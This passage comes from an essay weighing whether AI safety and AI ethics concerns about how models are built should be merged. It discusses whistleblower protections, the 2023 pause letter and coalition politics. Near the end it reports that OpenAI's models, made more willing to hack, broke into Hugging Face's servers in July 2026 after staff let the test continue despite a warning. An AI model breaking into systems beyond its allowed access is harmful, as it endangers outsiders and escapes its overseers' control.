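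Whistleblower laws can therefore serve both fields, but only if they cover the right people and complaints. The table applies California's law and a proposed federal amendment to four invented cases.

| Who reports what | California law | Proposed federal amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A safety employee reports that a model could help someone kill hundreds with a virus | Protected | Protected |
| The same employee reports a danger to 20 people | Protected only if the company broke a law | Probably protected |
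| A contractor who tests models reports the virus danger | Probably not protected | Protected |
| A labeller at a Kenyan outsourcing firm reports unpaid wages | Not protected | Probably not protected |

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that early drafts of California's bill covered contractors, but legislators removed that coverage. Safety researchers have as much reason as anyone to regret this because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the leading developers frequently use contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations. A contractor who spends all day getting a model to describe violence may be the first to notice both a dangerous capability and a colleague's breakdown.

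Full-time contractors on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but few would want to risk their income on that. The law does not protect outside evaluation firms either. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee the law does cover. That is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although the employee can also sue for damages.

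Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed adding the federal amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. It had not reached a vote when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August. It would protect employees and contractors who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They would not have to show that the company had broken a law or that more than 50 people might die.

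This would considerably help American contractors who test models, but it would do less for the labeller in Nairobi, because an employee of an outsourcing firm may not count as the developer's contractor and unpaid wages are not normally a danger to public health. The proposals also ban agreements that commit people to arbitration before a dispute arises. That would presumably help people whom a company had punished for speaking up, but not the Mercor contractors who want a court to hear their claims about pay.

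A law for both fields would protect anyone who works on a model, whoever employs them, and would let them report unpaid wages and psychological injuries as well as dangerous capabilities. A smaller step would stop companies from using confidentiality agreements against people who report any of these to the authorities. Because the reports would go to officials rather than the public, they would add little risk to the security of the model's weights.

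### Different causes

Critics of a merged category can accept all of this and still say that the two harms have different causes. The danger of an unreleased model comes from what it can do and who can access it, while extraction comes from how a company obtains labour, minerals and land. A company can have either problem without the other, like the imaginary company with well-paid staff and a dangerous model.

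One argument for common ground is that both problems share deeper causes. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes that concern both fields. A company racing a rival may skip a safety check and demand quick, cheap data labels.

But competition can reduce one harm while increasing the other. If every AI developer merged into a single company, it would have no rival to beat and could spend longer on testing. It would also be the only buyer of AI training data, so labellers could not leave for another client, and their pay might fall. A dozen developers competing for doctors to write training examples would probably pay the doctors more, but each would be under pressure to test less.

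Limited accountability is a more convincing common cause. In both cases, managers make decisions whose harms fall largely on others, who cannot easily hold them responsible. The same could be said of tobacco companies and banks, however. Such a general cause may explain why AI companies need regulation, but it does not show any special connection between stolen weights and unpaid labellers.

### Different remedies

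The case against merging the two senses is strongest on remedies. Fair pay for workers does not secure a model's weights. Limits on computing power might reduce both kinds of harm, by slowing dangerous models and saving electricity, but neither they nor better containment would raise a labeller's pay.

The methods differ as well. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) explain that safety engineers traditionally identify possible physical harms, estimate how likely and severe each is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. This works for a failing brake but much less well for systemic harms, such as discrimination, that build up gradually across a society. Fearnley and colleagues therefore oppose the broad definition of AI safety that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed in 2023. That definition included "upstream harms" such as poor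 labour practices.

However, Fearnley and colleagues want safety engineers to consider psychological harm, because researchers have become better at identifying and analysing it. They had the users of AI systems in mind, but there seems to be no methodological reason to exclude the people who make them. By this standard, a labeller's trauma would count as a safety problem. A poisoned river would too, since engineers already assess physical damage to the environment, but low pay would not. The methodological objection is a good reason to keep wages out of a safety assessment, but some of the harms that ethics researchers call extraction would still count as what safety researchers call danger.

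One institution can also provide different remedies. Albergotti (2024) doubted this in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, a column for the news site Semafor. He asked readers to imagine that the American agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check the safety of products and cut carbon emissions. It would clearly be overwhelmed. But the United States already handles workplace injuries and unpaid wages through separate agencies within one Department of Labor, without treating them as the same harm. Bristow and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, with different teams in an institution responsible for different concerns.

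### How one concern might crowd out the other

Some ethics researchers fear that a shared category would mostly serve safety. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Chen (2023) responded to a speech in which US Vice President Kamala Harris applied the word "safety" to both threats to humanity and harms that people already suffer. Chen thought this was clever politics but worried that people who wanted to challenge "data extraction and labor expropriation" might be able to demand only better auditing.

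Chen's evidence is a historical comparison from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety, meaning freedom from "lawless violence" such as attacks by white mobs. According to Murakawa, this made police violence look legitimate as long as officers followed procedure, so reformers ended up modernising the police instead of challenging them. Similarly, a company might pass a "harm of production" audit because its suppliers had filled in the right forms, even though wages had not changed.

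The comparison shows how this could happen, but a single case from another field is not enough to show that it will. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that worried Chen. California's law looks more like what Chen feared, since it covers safety frameworks and quarterly summaries but not data workers. But it crowded out action for those workers only if legislators would otherwise have acted, and there is no sign that they would have.

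Safety researchers fear the opposite, that a wider definition would dilute work on catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, also wanted people to be more precise. Others in the industry worried that "safety" would lose political support if it included disputes about diversity.

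Yudkowsky also guessed, without giving evidence, that researchers on bias wanted to broaden the word "safety" to end efforts to prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on AI rights at the White House, replied that the term had always been broad and that the British government was changing it by limiting its new AI Safety Institute to technical questions about advanced systems. Britain renamed that body the AI Security Institute in 2025, so the narrower view seems to have prevailed there.

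Both fears assume that attention is limited. Roytburg and Miller call the ethics version the "distraction argument", and warn of "deferred justice" if fairness has to wait until speculative dangers are under control. But attention to one subject can make people more interested in the other. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about harm from AI, half of them on ethics. If a burst of interest in safety cuts the ethics share to 40%, ethics still gets more coverage than before as long as the total rises above 125.

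Häggström cites two studies of what happens in practice. Grunewald (2023) looked at several measures of attention and funding, and found that AI ethics gained substantially in the rest of 2023 after warnings about extinction became prominent that spring. The release of GPT-4 at about the same time also increased general interest in AI, so the warnings may not have caused the gains. Friedrich (2023) avoided that problem by running an experiment, in which people who had first encountered safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethical ones.

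These results count against the claim that safety research deprives ethics research of support. They are weaker evidence about a merged category, because both studies concerned two subjects with separate names. Public alarm can benefit both causes when they raise money separately, but if they share a budget they have to divide it. Neither study looked specifically at production. Since most ethics papers are about other things, data work and mining could lose support even if ethics as a whole gained it.

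### The reply to the pause letter

The best-known clash between the fields was over an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), also asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not quickly agree to pause.

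The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, all four criticised the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Their list of present harms began with worker exploitation and data theft, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

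Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). When industry leaders issued a statement about extinction in May 2023, Bender objected that such warnings distract from data theft and energy use, according to Goudarzi (2023).

The four therefore share the fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from extraction. But they also partly supported the argument from secrecy. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they ask regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. METR would also want transparency and accountability.

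Roytburg and Miller treat broad support for the 2023 moratorium as evidence that both fields reject the unrestrained spread of AI. The four authors' reply shows that this agreement was limited. They also wanted to restrain the companies, but not for the letter's reasons. A pause would also have done little for labellers, and some might have lost work during it.

Later events weakened one part of the reply, its complaint that the letter directed attention to the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds". In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at the time of the letter. The models posed a real danger to outsiders, whether or not they had minds.

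The longer passage that Axbom (2023) quoted also puts responsibility on the people who build AI systems rather than on the systems themselves, and later events support this view. OpenAI had made its models more willing to hack, and its staff let the test continue after a warning. Safety researchers can accept this point without giving up their own concerns, because METR's worries about theft and misuse by employees are about what people do with models, and nearly all its remedies are things companies should do.

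### An alliance without a merger

Häggström, who leans towards AI safety, wants AI ethics and AI safety to be allies. The essay adds a third camp, accelerationists, who think the main danger is that regulation will slow AI down. Ethics and safety researchers both want more caution than accelerationists do, so Häggström sees them as natural partners against that camp.

Some ethics researchers group safety researchers with accelerationists. Émile Torres argues that both come from the same futurist movements, and that safety researchers will join the race to build superintelligent AI once they think they can control it. Häggström finds some truth in this, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction and then continued the race. But a shared history is weak evidence about what someone wants now, and many safety researchers have since called for slower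 development.

Two groups can form an alliance because they share an opponent, even if the harms they object to are different. Häggström's main example comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who don't want AI to kill them face the same problem, because companies cannot control their models. This is a good argument about how models behave, but it does not apply to extraction, because a company with perfect control over its models could still refuse to pay its labellers.

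Bristow and colleagues also favour cooperation, but they deny that there are two camps to unite. People disagree about many separate questions, such as how fast AI will improve and how much power its makers should have, and plenty of researchers hold a mixture of views. They still think progress in one field is likely to be progress in the other. Among remedies for the harms of building AI, this is true of better whistleblower laws but not of most others.

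They also report that some ethics researchers want safety researchers to concede that talk of extinction benefits AI companies whether or not the risk is real. It can attract investors and recruits, and draw regulators' attention away from less dramatic subjects such as pay. This applies particularly to danger before release, because a company that withholds a model as too dangerous is also telling investors how powerful the model is. Safety researchers could concede this with little harm to their case, since a warning can be true even if it benefits the company that issues it.

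Relations between the fields may be improving. *Studying People to Study AI* notes that some scholars who work in both have increasingly tried to close the gap. Bristow and colleagues want the two sides to settle more of their disputes with evidence. The fear of crowding out is a good one to test first. A researcher could repeat Friedrich's experiment with a story about stolen weights and one about unpaid labellers, show some people both stories under a single heading such as "harm of production", and see which problem they then wanted to spend money on.
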